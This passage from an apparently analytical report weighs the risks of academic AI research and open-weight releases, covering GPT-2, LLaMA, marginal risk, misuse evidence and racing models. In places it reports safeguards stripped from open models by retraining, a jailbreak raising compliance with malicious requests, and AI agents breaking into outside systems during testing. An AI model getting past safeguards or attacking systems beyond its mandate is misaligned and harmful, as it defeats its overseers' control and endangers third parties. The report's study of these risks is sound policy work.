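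Many such discoveries also take little compute. Barnett estimated that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations with eight H100 chips. The experiments for FlashAttention took 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a millionth of the compute for Grok 4. A leading company can run thousands of experiments of that size, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research at these companies. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that improvements to training data look like progress automated researchers could make by trial and error. Academics add less to the frontier the faster companies can make the same discoveries themselves.

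This reply is weaker for developers further behind. A company with plenty of chips but few good researchers may not rediscover a method for years, and AI systems can help it use a published one. Automation at the leading companies therefore reduces one of the two harms in the example but leaves the other largely in place. It may even worsen the second harm, because the leaders will have more secret methods for academics to rediscover and publish.

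Another reply is that methods found at small scale often fail at large scale. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Arcee had a similar experience with the Muon optimizer. *Trinity*, an AI Council talk about the company's 400-billion-parameter model, covers "what broke" when the team first ran Muon at scale, according to its abstract. A company therefore has to test a university's result before using it in a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and this testing may account for much of the cost of innovation.

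FlashAttention was less exposed to this problem because it computes the same result as ordinary attention at any size. More importantly, the reply becomes weaker as academic projects grow. Marin published which choices still worked as its models got larger, so a developer who follows its recipe can skip some of the testing. Larger runs make academic findings more relevant to safety but also more useful to competitors. A university group that studies scaling only with very small models causes less spillover, but it also learns less about how large models behave.

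Safety research has spillovers too. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system from people's judgements of its behaviour, partly because it is hard to write down a safe goal. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) includes it among 26 innovations behind the largest language models of the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which does a similar job with less computation, can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to write better advertising copy.

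Spillover alone is therefore not a good reason to oppose a project, unless one is also prepared to give up much of alignment research. Projects should be judged by how much they improve safety relative to the capability they pass to other developers. A faster optimizer does badly by that standard, since its only direct contribution to safety is to reduce the compute that experiments need. That contribution isn't negligible, though. If training had taken 3.6 times less compute, for example, Tice and colleagues could have trained each version of their model three times instead of once.

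### When publishing favours defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a more general way to judge publications that could help people do harm. They ask whether attackers and defenders would each get the knowledge even without publication, and whether each group could use it. They also ask whether an effective defence exists and how hard it would be to put in place.

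In computer security, publishing a flaw is often the better choice, because the program's maker can usually fix it within weeks and send the correction to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that AI research works this way, because AI can exploit social habits that are hard to change. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that carries a risk of misuse harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. They don't weigh the other benefits of science, which they think are mostly large.

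They argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. For training methods, these are mostly mid-level developers, because the leading companies already know many of the methods and an ordinary criminal can't afford a large training run. A strong engineering team needs only a paper, as the Falcon developers showed by writing their own version of FlashAttention. Finished code such as vLLM helps people with less skill. Withholding code would therefore slow weaker developers but have little effect on stronger ones.

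Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common defence of publishing, that another group would soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This conflicts with the counterfactual measure used so far, which holds a university responsible only for how much sooner it published than another group would have. A conference or funder setting rules for everyone should ask Shevlane and Dafoe's question, because no group would have a reason to hold back if each could excuse itself by pointing to the next. The counterfactual measure is still useful to someone deciding whether to support one more project while all the others carry on, since that person needs to know what the project would change.

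Most training methods have no particular defensive use. Knowing how FlashAttention works doesn't help anyone detect a cyberattack or a deceptive model. Attackers without a large cluster also gain little from a better training method until someone uses it to train a model and releases the weights.

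## What follows when model weights are released

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the result of its training without paying for it, so an attacker who could never afford to train the model can easily afford to run it. Marin's 32B model took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Running it takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 6.4 × 10¹³ for a 1,000-token answer, so training it took as much computation as generating almost 20 billion such answers.

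### Why a release is permanent

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the company's larger open-weight model, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. If someone found a serious fault in that model, OpenAI could take down its own copy but could not withdraw the copies others had already downloaded.

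Safeguards are also weaker on a downloaded model. A company that runs its own model usually adds separate programs to check users' requests and the model's answers, but someone who has the weights can leave those programs out. They can also retrain the model to undo its built-in refusals. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training will defeat any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the process slow and expensive. One way to do that is to filter dangerous subjects out of the training data, as O'Brien's team did.

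Once a model's weights are released, only one person has to remove its safeguards, because others can download the modified version. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of GPT-OSS without its safeguards appeared after OpenAI released it.

The developer of an open-weight model often can't tell how many people use it or what they use it for, which makes its harms and benefits hard to measure.

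### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use the model to automate spam, fake accounts and false news. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company released smaller versions in stages, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the full model, and hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss what to publish.

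Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a copy by June. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that the project took 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google provided the expensive part, time on its TPU chips, for free and without a formal application. Leahy said he would publish the weights on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, and defended the plan in an essay of about 11,000 words.

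Six days later Leahy changed his mind. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes his account. Three OpenAI researchers had talked with him for an hour and failed to persuade him, but Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, succeeded with a different argument. Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2, but he now accepted that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model. He thought researchers should by then already be used to delaying a release when a colleague raised a safety concern.

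His model also turned out to be much worse than OpenAI's. Leahy compared them in *Addendum* by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. On a set of Wikipedia articles, OpenAI's model scored 18.67 and his scored 43.79. The gap in loss was

ln(43.79) − ln(18.67) ≈ 0.85

which is very large for two models of the same size. Leahy doubted that his copy was as dangerous as even the smallest version OpenAI had already released. He still kept it private, because someone might save compute by starting from it and because publishing it would undercut his argument. One commenter on LessWrong called the gesture purely symbolic.

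By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-size model. Later that month, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University released one, described in *OpenGPT-2*. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students with no experience of language modelling. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided. They reasoned that if they could copy GPT-2, so could many others, and that large language models were also the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Their model's perplexity was close to GPT-2's on most test sets.

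The students' dataset may have mattered more than their model. OpenAI had not published GPT-2's training text, so the students collected and released a substitute, OpenWebText. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported close to 500,000 downloads of the dataset a month.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. The company reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far but could not know of every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By 2024, anyone could train a model of that class for about $20, according to Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024).

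Even if Leahy's copy had worked, withholding it would have kept a full-size GPT-2 from the public for less than two months. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. When several groups can each release something, the group most in favour decides for everyone. If n groups each release independently with probability p, then

P(at least one release) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

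If six groups each have an independent 20% chance of releasing a model, the probability that at least one does is 74%. If one group holds back, the probability falls only to 67%. If a shared norm lowers all six groups' chances to 5%, it falls to 26%. Leahy's final argument was about creating such a norm, which is a better reason for restraint than keeping one model private. But his appeal did not persuade everyone who could have released a copy, since the Brown students released theirs about two months later.

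### Leahy and EleutherAI

In July 2020 Leahy founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao to replicate GPT-3 in the open. The group released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022, which was for a time the largest open-source language model.

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model?* defended releasing large models on safety grounds. It argued that some important safety research needs access to them, and that GPT-3 had already shown that models of that size were not catastrophically dangerous. It also argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed that scaling up a simple design worked. After that, any well-funded organisation could build a similar model. But EleutherAI said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters.

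*Publication decisions for large language models* estimates the effect of OpenAI's decision to withhold the code for training GPT-3. It estimates that publishing the code would have brought forward GPT-NeoX-20B, which volunteers built, by about two months (range one to six months) and Meta's OPT-175B by about two weeks (range one to six weeks). These ranges are wide, and both estimates are one researcher's judgement. They suggest that withholding code slows volunteers much more than it slows a large company.

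Leahy later founded Conjecture, a safety company that keeps its research private by default. He said in Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3* that some of EleutherAI's downstream effects "may not have been a good idea". By June 2023, he was warning in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* that there would be no off button for AI systems running on hobbyists' computers around the world. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in *The CEO has been inconsistent over time regarding his position* that he had gone from one extreme to the other without substantial new evidence. Leahy replied that EleutherAI had never favoured releasing everything and had held back some discoveries. The limit in the group's own essay supports him on that point, although Conjecture's policy was far more restrictive.

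Leahy's change of practice doesn't show that the earlier releases were harmful. Researchers used GPT-J and GPT-Neo to study how models work internally, and he has defended releasing GPT-J for that reason, though he accepts that it may have been a mistake.

### LLaMA and Alpaca in 2023

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted the weights online, where anyone could download them.

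If a thousand people receive the weights and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is about 63%. Giving approved researchers copies is therefore much less secure than letting the same people study the model on the developer's computers.

Like other models without post-training, LLaMA was poor at following instructions. On March 13, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), where Marin later began, announced Alpaca, a version that followed them much better. According to Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), the team used one of OpenAI's models to produce 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. The project cost less than $600, most of which went to OpenAI for generating the text. In the team's tests, Alpaca behaved much like the OpenAI model that had written its training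 examples.

Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* reports that by March 14, someone had the smallest LLaMA model running on an old Pixel 5 phone at one token per second.

The Stanford team prohibited commercial use of Alpaca, admitted that it had not designed adequate safety measures, and let the public try the model only through a website. It closed the website on March 21, citing "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters" (The Stanford Daily, *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023). This withdrew the only version Stanford could monitor, but the code and the 52,000 examples stayed public, so anyone with a copy of LLaMA could rebuild the model.

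More models followed within weeks. The software company Databricks built its first Dolly model from two academic releases by fine-tuning EleutherAI's GPT-J on Stanford's examples. A group from Berkeley and other universities spent about $300 training Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. In July Meta released Llama 2 and allowed most companies to use it commercially.

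Stanford's decision to publish the recipe probably brought such models forward by a few weeks at most. A team led by University of Washington researchers had already published a method for having a model write its own training examples, and Vicuna appeared 17 days after Alpaca with different data. Meta's release of the weights mattered much more, because pretraining LLaMA had cost millions of dollars and few others could have done it. Withholding academic work therefore matters most when others would struggle to replace it. This is rarely the case when a university fine-tunes someone else's model, but it might be when a university trains the strongest open model.

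### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed a way to assess marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people can already do. In symbols,

marginal risk = R(A + m) − R(A)

where A is everything already available, including other models and search engines, m is the new model, and R is the expected harm.

In Kapoor and colleagues' six-step framework, an analyst identifies a specific threat, estimates the risk without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found most of them incomplete. For example, finding dangerous biological information in a model's answers shows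 little about marginal risk unless researchers also check how easily someone could find the same information online.

Marin's 32B model is a good case of an academic model that trails other open models. The results on Marin's model card put it behind Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B on several of the harder tests:

| Test | Marin 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 34.0 | 39.0 |
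| Difficult questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 45.1 | 57.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 42.7 | 48.8 |

Releasing Marin's model probably added close to zero risk. A criminal looking for help with software or chemistry would do better with Qwen, which anyone could already download. Marin's model also had only 2,272 downloads in the most recent month listed on its model card, compared with millions for gpt-oss-120b.

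The one important exception is a model that trails on average but leads in a dangerous specialty. If companies began removing hazardous biology from the training data of all their open-weight models, a university that trained on unfiltered text could release the open model most useful to a would-be bioterrorist, even if that model were worse at almost everything else. General benchmarks would not reveal this risk.

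An academic model that leads the others needs a different analysis. Stronger closed models would still exist, but their developers could refuse requests and close accounts. A rough estimate of the added harm is

added harm ≈ h × t

where h is the extra harm per month from having the model openly available, and t is the number of months until someone else would have released an equal one. If a company is about to release a similar model, t is small. If companies or governments have decided to stop releasing such models, t could be years. A leading academic release would therefore do the most damage in a world where everyone else was holding back.

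Critics of marginal risk point out that many small increments can add up to a large one. Suppose each new open model makes attackers 5% more effective than the best one before it, and each developer considers 5% acceptable. After 20 releases, attackers are

1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

times as effective, although every release passed the test. GPT-2 is an early example of this reasoning. People rated the credibility of text from its three largest versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI gave the small final step as a reason to release the full model. But OpenAI itself had released the version it used for comparison, only three months earlier.

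The same problem arose with GPT-OSS. Before releasing it, OpenAI trained a copy for malicious tasks and concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models. Petropoulos and colleagues call comparison with existing models a "moving target". They add that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without publishing comparable tests.

The objection is right about rules for the whole field, so a regulator should compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do before any open model was available, or set a level of danger that no release may exceed. The objection has much less force against a model that trails existing models in every dangerous specialty, because releasing it does not raise the best available capability. Attackers would still use Qwen even if twenty models like Marin's 32B were released.

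### Evidence of misuse and the dispute after Mythos

The clearest harm so far comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight models are now the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They also report thousands of text models that people have retrained to remove safeguards, and some trained specifically for malicious tasks. These numbers show that people want such models and can easily make them, but they don't measure how much crime the models have caused.

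Evidence of catastrophic harm is much weaker. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (August 2025) argued that even the best models gave bad actors negligible advantages, and that there was little evidence that open models materially raised catastrophic risk. It also accepted that developers might be unable to withdraw a model if they discovered dangerous abilities after releasing it. Models have since become far better at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

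In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. In May 2026 the center judged that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in capability.

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had restricted other people's access to the model because of its skill at hacking. If open-weight models stayed eight months behind, one with similar abilities would appear around the end of 2026.

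That prospect started a dispute about whether the United States should restrict such models. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) wrote in July that an open-weight model would inevitably reach Mythos's level soon. He expected the government to ban or indefinitely delay models well above the level of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Lambert, who has worked on open models, thought a ban would be a serious mistake. He argued that unless China banned the same models, criminals could still get them and law-abiding Americans could not. He thought only a global agreement could limit how capable open models become, and that none was close.

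Lambert also denied that closed models are reliably secure. Outsiders had gained unauthorised access to Mythos while Anthropic was still limiting it to a small private test. The programmer who blogs as antirez argued similarly that a single employee could leak a closed model's weights. By contrast, developers release open models after testing them, and usually after similar abilities have been available through a company's interface for some time.

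*The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* (Frank) argues that the main obstacles to biological and chemical weapons are practical skill, laboratories, materials and detection, so governments should strengthen those controls directly. The industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) defends open-weight models by pointing to the history of open-source software as a shared foundation for American companies and government agencies.

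*Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that openness can undermine safety when nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it. Petropoulos and colleagues want stricter conditions for more capable models, perhaps including giving the weights only to verified users. They also fear that one serious incident could turn the public against open models.

Lambert is right that a national ban would do little about models already available abroad. But in comparing open models with closed ones, he overlooks what happens after a security failure. Anthropic can shut out an intruder who gets into its interface, but nobody can take back a public release. A leak of weights would be just as permanent, which is a good reason for companies to protect them but doesn't make deliberate release safer. Frank's argument about laboratories and materials applies poorly to hacking, which requires neither.

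The delay between closed and open models may reduce the danger from hacking. If a closed model finds a flaw in widely used software and the makers fix it before an open model can find it, the open model is less useful to an attacker. An eight-month delay is enough time to fix many programs, though hospitals, factories and home devices often run old software for years. Academic models usually arrive later still, which gives defenders more time to prepare. But if the first open model with Mythos's abilities were an academic one, it would shorten the delay.

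### Safety testing by academic projects

Marin's team released its 32B model without safety tuning or evaluation, according to the model card, which urges users to be cautious and warns against letting the model act fully autonomously. The lack of tuning is not very surprising, because this is a base model with no post-training, and anyone could have removed any refusals that tuning added. The lack of evaluation is harder to defend, because the team ran 19 tests of general ability, and a few on dangerous biology or hacking would have shown whether the model was unusually strong in either.

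Ai2 does more with Olmo. It includes examples of suitable refusals in the post-training data and reports how the finished models handle harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless questions that sound dangerous. The Apertus team filtered toxic text and some personal information out of its training data, and tested the models for bias, toxicity and compliance with harmful requests. The team also offers a filter to remove personal data from the model's answers. It advises users to download a new version of the filter every six months, but they can run the model without it.

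Such tests suit a chatbot better than public weights because they measure how the model behaves as released, whereas a determined attacker will retrain it first. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI retrained a copy for malicious tasks and compared it with other available models, which comes much closer to measuring marginal risk. A small project may not need to do this for a model well behind Qwen, but a project whose model might surpass other available models would need to do it before publishing the weights, because it could report the risk afterwards but not withdraw them.

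## Whether more participants intensify the race

Academic work could do harm even if nobody misuses an academic model. If universities help weaker developers catch up, the leading developers may respond by taking less care. This argument holds only if open research shrinks the leaders' advantage, a smaller advantage makes them less cautious, and less caution makes a disaster more likely.

The evidence on spillover showed that published methods help followers. However, academics supply a small share of the methods that large developers use. Skipping tests and safeguards almost certainly raises the risk. People disagree mostly about whether close rivals make a leader less careful, and whether universities change the gap between rivals enough to matter.

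### A model of racing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the link between competition and caution into a simple game. Several teams try to build the first extremely powerful AI. Chance gives each team a skill level c between 0 and some maximum μ, and each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

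score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill. The leader's skill is 1.5, the follower's is 1.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.9. To beat that, the follower would have to lower its safety to just under 0.3, which would give it almost a 30% chance of an outcome worth 1. If it stays behind, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of about 0.3, so the follower has no reason to lower its safety, and the leader wins with a 40% risk of disaster. If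 the leader were any more careful, the follower would try to overtake it. The leader's safety therefore equals the gap in skill divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Now suppose a university publishes a method that the leader already has, and it adds 0.2 to the follower's skill. The gap shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the risk of disaster doubles to 80%. If the method is instead new to both teams and adds 0.2 to each team's skill, the gap and the risk stay the same.

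Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for the average risk over all the skill levels that chance might produce. When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the risk with n teams is

risk = 1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least en. With five teams, maximum enmity and a maximum skill of 2, that is 1 − 2/5, or 60%. The table gives the results of this formula and two others for a maximum skill of 2, which means that skill can add two points to a team's score while dropping every precaution adds only one.

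| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no skills are known | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all skills are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge of who is ahead all make the race more dangerous in these examples. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, but the other two results have exceptions. When the maximum skill is 4, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own skill, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only unskilled teams take risks in that case, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know each other's skills can be safer than teams that know only their own.

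The percentages depend on invented values, and nobody has measured μ or e for real AI developers. The game also has a single finish line, while companies release a new model every few months and can change their precautions each time. Leading companies still have some room for caution. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But the same article covers a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The petition is fairly good evidence for the link between close rivals and less caution, since the signers work at these companies.

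### What rivals know about one another

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, which is about two countries, the chance that country 1 wins is

P(1 wins) = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are the two scores and e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.72. The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. If country 1 leads by 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 98% of the time when m is 20.

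Countries that discover they are far apart in skill tend to compete less, while countries that discover they are close cut corners to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the corner-cutting outweighs the reduced competition only when small leads are very decisive. In one of their examples, public knowledge of skills made the race safer than private knowledge as long as m, which measures how decisive a small lead is, was below about 6.

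They illustrate this with historical cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented some of that buildup. After the Soviet launch of Sputnik, by contrast, the United States knew it was only slightly behind, and launched its own satellite within four months. These cases show that secrecy doesn't always make a race less intense, but they are few and were chosen to fit the model, so they can't confirm it.

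For academic work, the more interesting parameter may be m, which Emery-Xu and colleagues expect to be high when developers can see clearly how effort turns into results. Early estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons. Once physicists had narrowed the range, the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take, and it spent far more on the project. Scaling laws similarly let AI developers estimate what another billion dollars of compute will buy. Public research on scaling laws could therefore make the race more decisive even if it gave nobody a better model. One more academic study probably has little effect, since the leading companies have fitted their own scaling laws for years.

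Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered a race in which the loser can cause a disaster too, so its precautions matter as much as the winner's. When enmity is 0.9 and neither country knows its own skill, each chooses only about 55% as much safety as in the original game, unless the race was calm enough for both to be fully careful anyway. Each country bears the whole burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. This version fits AI in 2026 better than the original game does, because models have already attacked outside computers during testing, which can happen at a company that isn't in first place.

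Whether a narrower gap raises the risk depends on how hostile the rivals are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, so helping it catch up is harmful. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk between bitter enemies. Someone who believes that the United States and China are bitter enemies therefore can't assume that a longer American lead is safer.

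### Openness and the option to wait

Bostrom later applied this reasoning to openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought the most important harm would come near the end of the race. Suppose a developer has built an extremely capable system and needs six more months to make it controllable. A developer with a year's lead can take that time, but if several others have the same algorithms and code, waiting may let the least careful of them take the lead. A developer in that position would also fall behind if it adopted a safety measure that made its AI much slower than a rival's.

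Bostrom worried less that openness would speed up AI in general, because he expected that effect to be modest. He also saw benefits in openness. Outsiders may improve safety research more than capability research, since developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. Developers would also have less reason to put speed before safety if they expected to share in the benefits of advanced AI whoever built it first. In the table above, if the number of teams rises from two to five while enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk rises only from 42% to 45% when all skills are known. But nothing suggests that academic releases have made OpenAI, Anthropic or their Chinese competitors less hostile to one another.

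The effect of openness also depends on what a project shares. Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals almost entirely good, and openness about algorithms and code the most worrying. Even for code, he thought early openness might do little harm, because the information would have spread anyway by the time the race became critical. That was a reasonable defence of publishing in 2017. It is weaker now that Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He could be wrong about the date, but if he is right, methods published in 2026 will still be fairly new by then.

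Bostrom also pointed out that when everyone has the same algorithms, compute and data decide who leads. If academics published all their recipes, the leading companies would therefore keep most of their advantage over small developers, which have far less compute, but less of their advantage over rivals that also have a great deal of it.

### Whether an academic team counts as a competitor

In the game, every team wants to win and will give up safety to do so, and more teams usually mean more danger. A university project counts as another such team only if it has the same motives. A team with zero enmity would never give up safety to overtake anyone, because it would be just as happy if a rival built a safe AI. The leader would have no reason to fear it, even if the two were almost equally skilled.

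Academic projects come closer to that description than companies do, though they have their own pressures, such as Marin's December deadline. The Marin team wasn't trying to beat OpenAI and was too far behind to do so. When every team's skill is known, only the gap between the two strongest teams matters, so a university in tenth place has no effect on the leader's choice. According to Axios, companies don't slow down because of competition between American companies and the fear of losing the lead to China.

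An academic project therefore affects the race mainly through companies that do want to win. Its publications can make those companies more skilled, and its members can join or start one.

### From GLM-130B to GLM-5.3

The best test of that worry is GLM-130B, an open-weight model that Tsinghua University in Beijing released in August 2022. It has 130 billion parameters and was trained on about 400 billion tokens of Chinese and English. By C ≈ 6ND, training took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than for BLOOM, which had come out a month earlier. Four years later, Zhipu, the company behind GLM-130B's successors, was worth about $62 billion. Zhipu now uses the name Z.ai abroad (TechNode, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026).

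Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. It was the highest-ranked open-weight model on several major tests, according to 凤凰网's *智谱正式发布GLM-5.3* (2026), a Chinese news report. On Zhipu's own coding test, it scored 31.4% to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8's 29.5% and used less than half as much text per task. It also matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at reviewing source code and finding security flaws. Zhipu planned to release the weights two weeks later, after testing the model's safety and strengthening its safeguards.

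Two Tsinghua computer scientists, Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, founded Zhipu, a serious competitor to American companies, in 2019, three years before Tsinghua's open model GLM-130B. The company therefore did not grow out of the model, though it may appear to have. Zhipu paid for the model's computing time, and some of its staff were co-authors. Because a company that sells AI was so closely involved, GLM-130B only partly fits this report's definition of an academic project.

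Publishing the model probably had little to do with Zhipu's later success. The team would have learned as much about training a large model if it had kept the weights private, although the release did bring it attention. The news report attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, since the two share a base model. A pretraining run from 2022 can't have contributed much directly to that improvement.

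Tsinghua itself mattered much more. Tang's research group produced Zhipu's founders and early technology. Tang also taught Yang Zhilin, a founder of Moonshot AI, which released Kimi K3 a month before GLM-5.3 came out. Another Tsinghua laboratory produced ModelBest, which makes small open-weight models. Without Tsinghua's research on language models, China would probably have fewer strong AI companies today.

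Alibaba and DeepSeek, neither of which began as a university project, would still have existed. If Zhipu alone had never existed, the best open-weight model in August 2026 would probably have been Kimi K3, which was only a month old. Without Moonshot as well, the delay might have been several months, though some of the same people would probably have worked for other companies. The case shows that university research can produce competitors, but it is weak evidence that open publication does, because a secret project with the same staff might have led to the same company.

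### People who move to companies

Zhipu's history suggests that people carry more knowledge from universities to companies than papers do. The best figures come from a study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin. Between 2004 and 2018, 211 AI professors left North American universities, 149 for jobs in industry and 62 to found companies. Afterwards, the universities they left produced fewer AI entrepreneurs. *From Campus to Community Part Two* (Ruff, 2026) uses the study to argue that academia is losing its ability to build open technology.

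That last finding complicates the racing argument, because a professor who stays in academia may train the founders of several companies instead of immediately strengthening one. The figures also end before ChatGPT's release and cover professors in every branch of AI, so they are weak evidence about the engineers who run large training projects. Ruff notes that the recent increase in new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada went to academic jobs and not to companies, which suggests that talent doesn't flow only to industry.

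Open consortia have also lost people to companies. Leo Gao, one of EleutherAI's founders, now works at OpenAI. Axios quotes Gao, a signatory of the petition for a slowdown, as saying, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." A company that hires from an open project gets someone who knows how to train models and who may also argue for caution.

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people to move in the opposite direction in his essay "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". An open project could give some of those who leave a place to keep working on large models. It couldn't take many, since Open Athena has ten full-time engineers on Marin and more than 1,200 people signed the petition.

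Amodei gives a reason to doubt that leaving would help. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei claims that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If that works, a useful pressure would disappear if all the safety-minded staff left. But he also admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even the leading companies' best practices are inadequate. A researcher who moves to an open project avoids that trade-off only if the project itself adds little to capabilities.

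### The danger of concentration

Supporters of open research accept that fewer developers might race less, but they think having very few developers is dangerous in itself.

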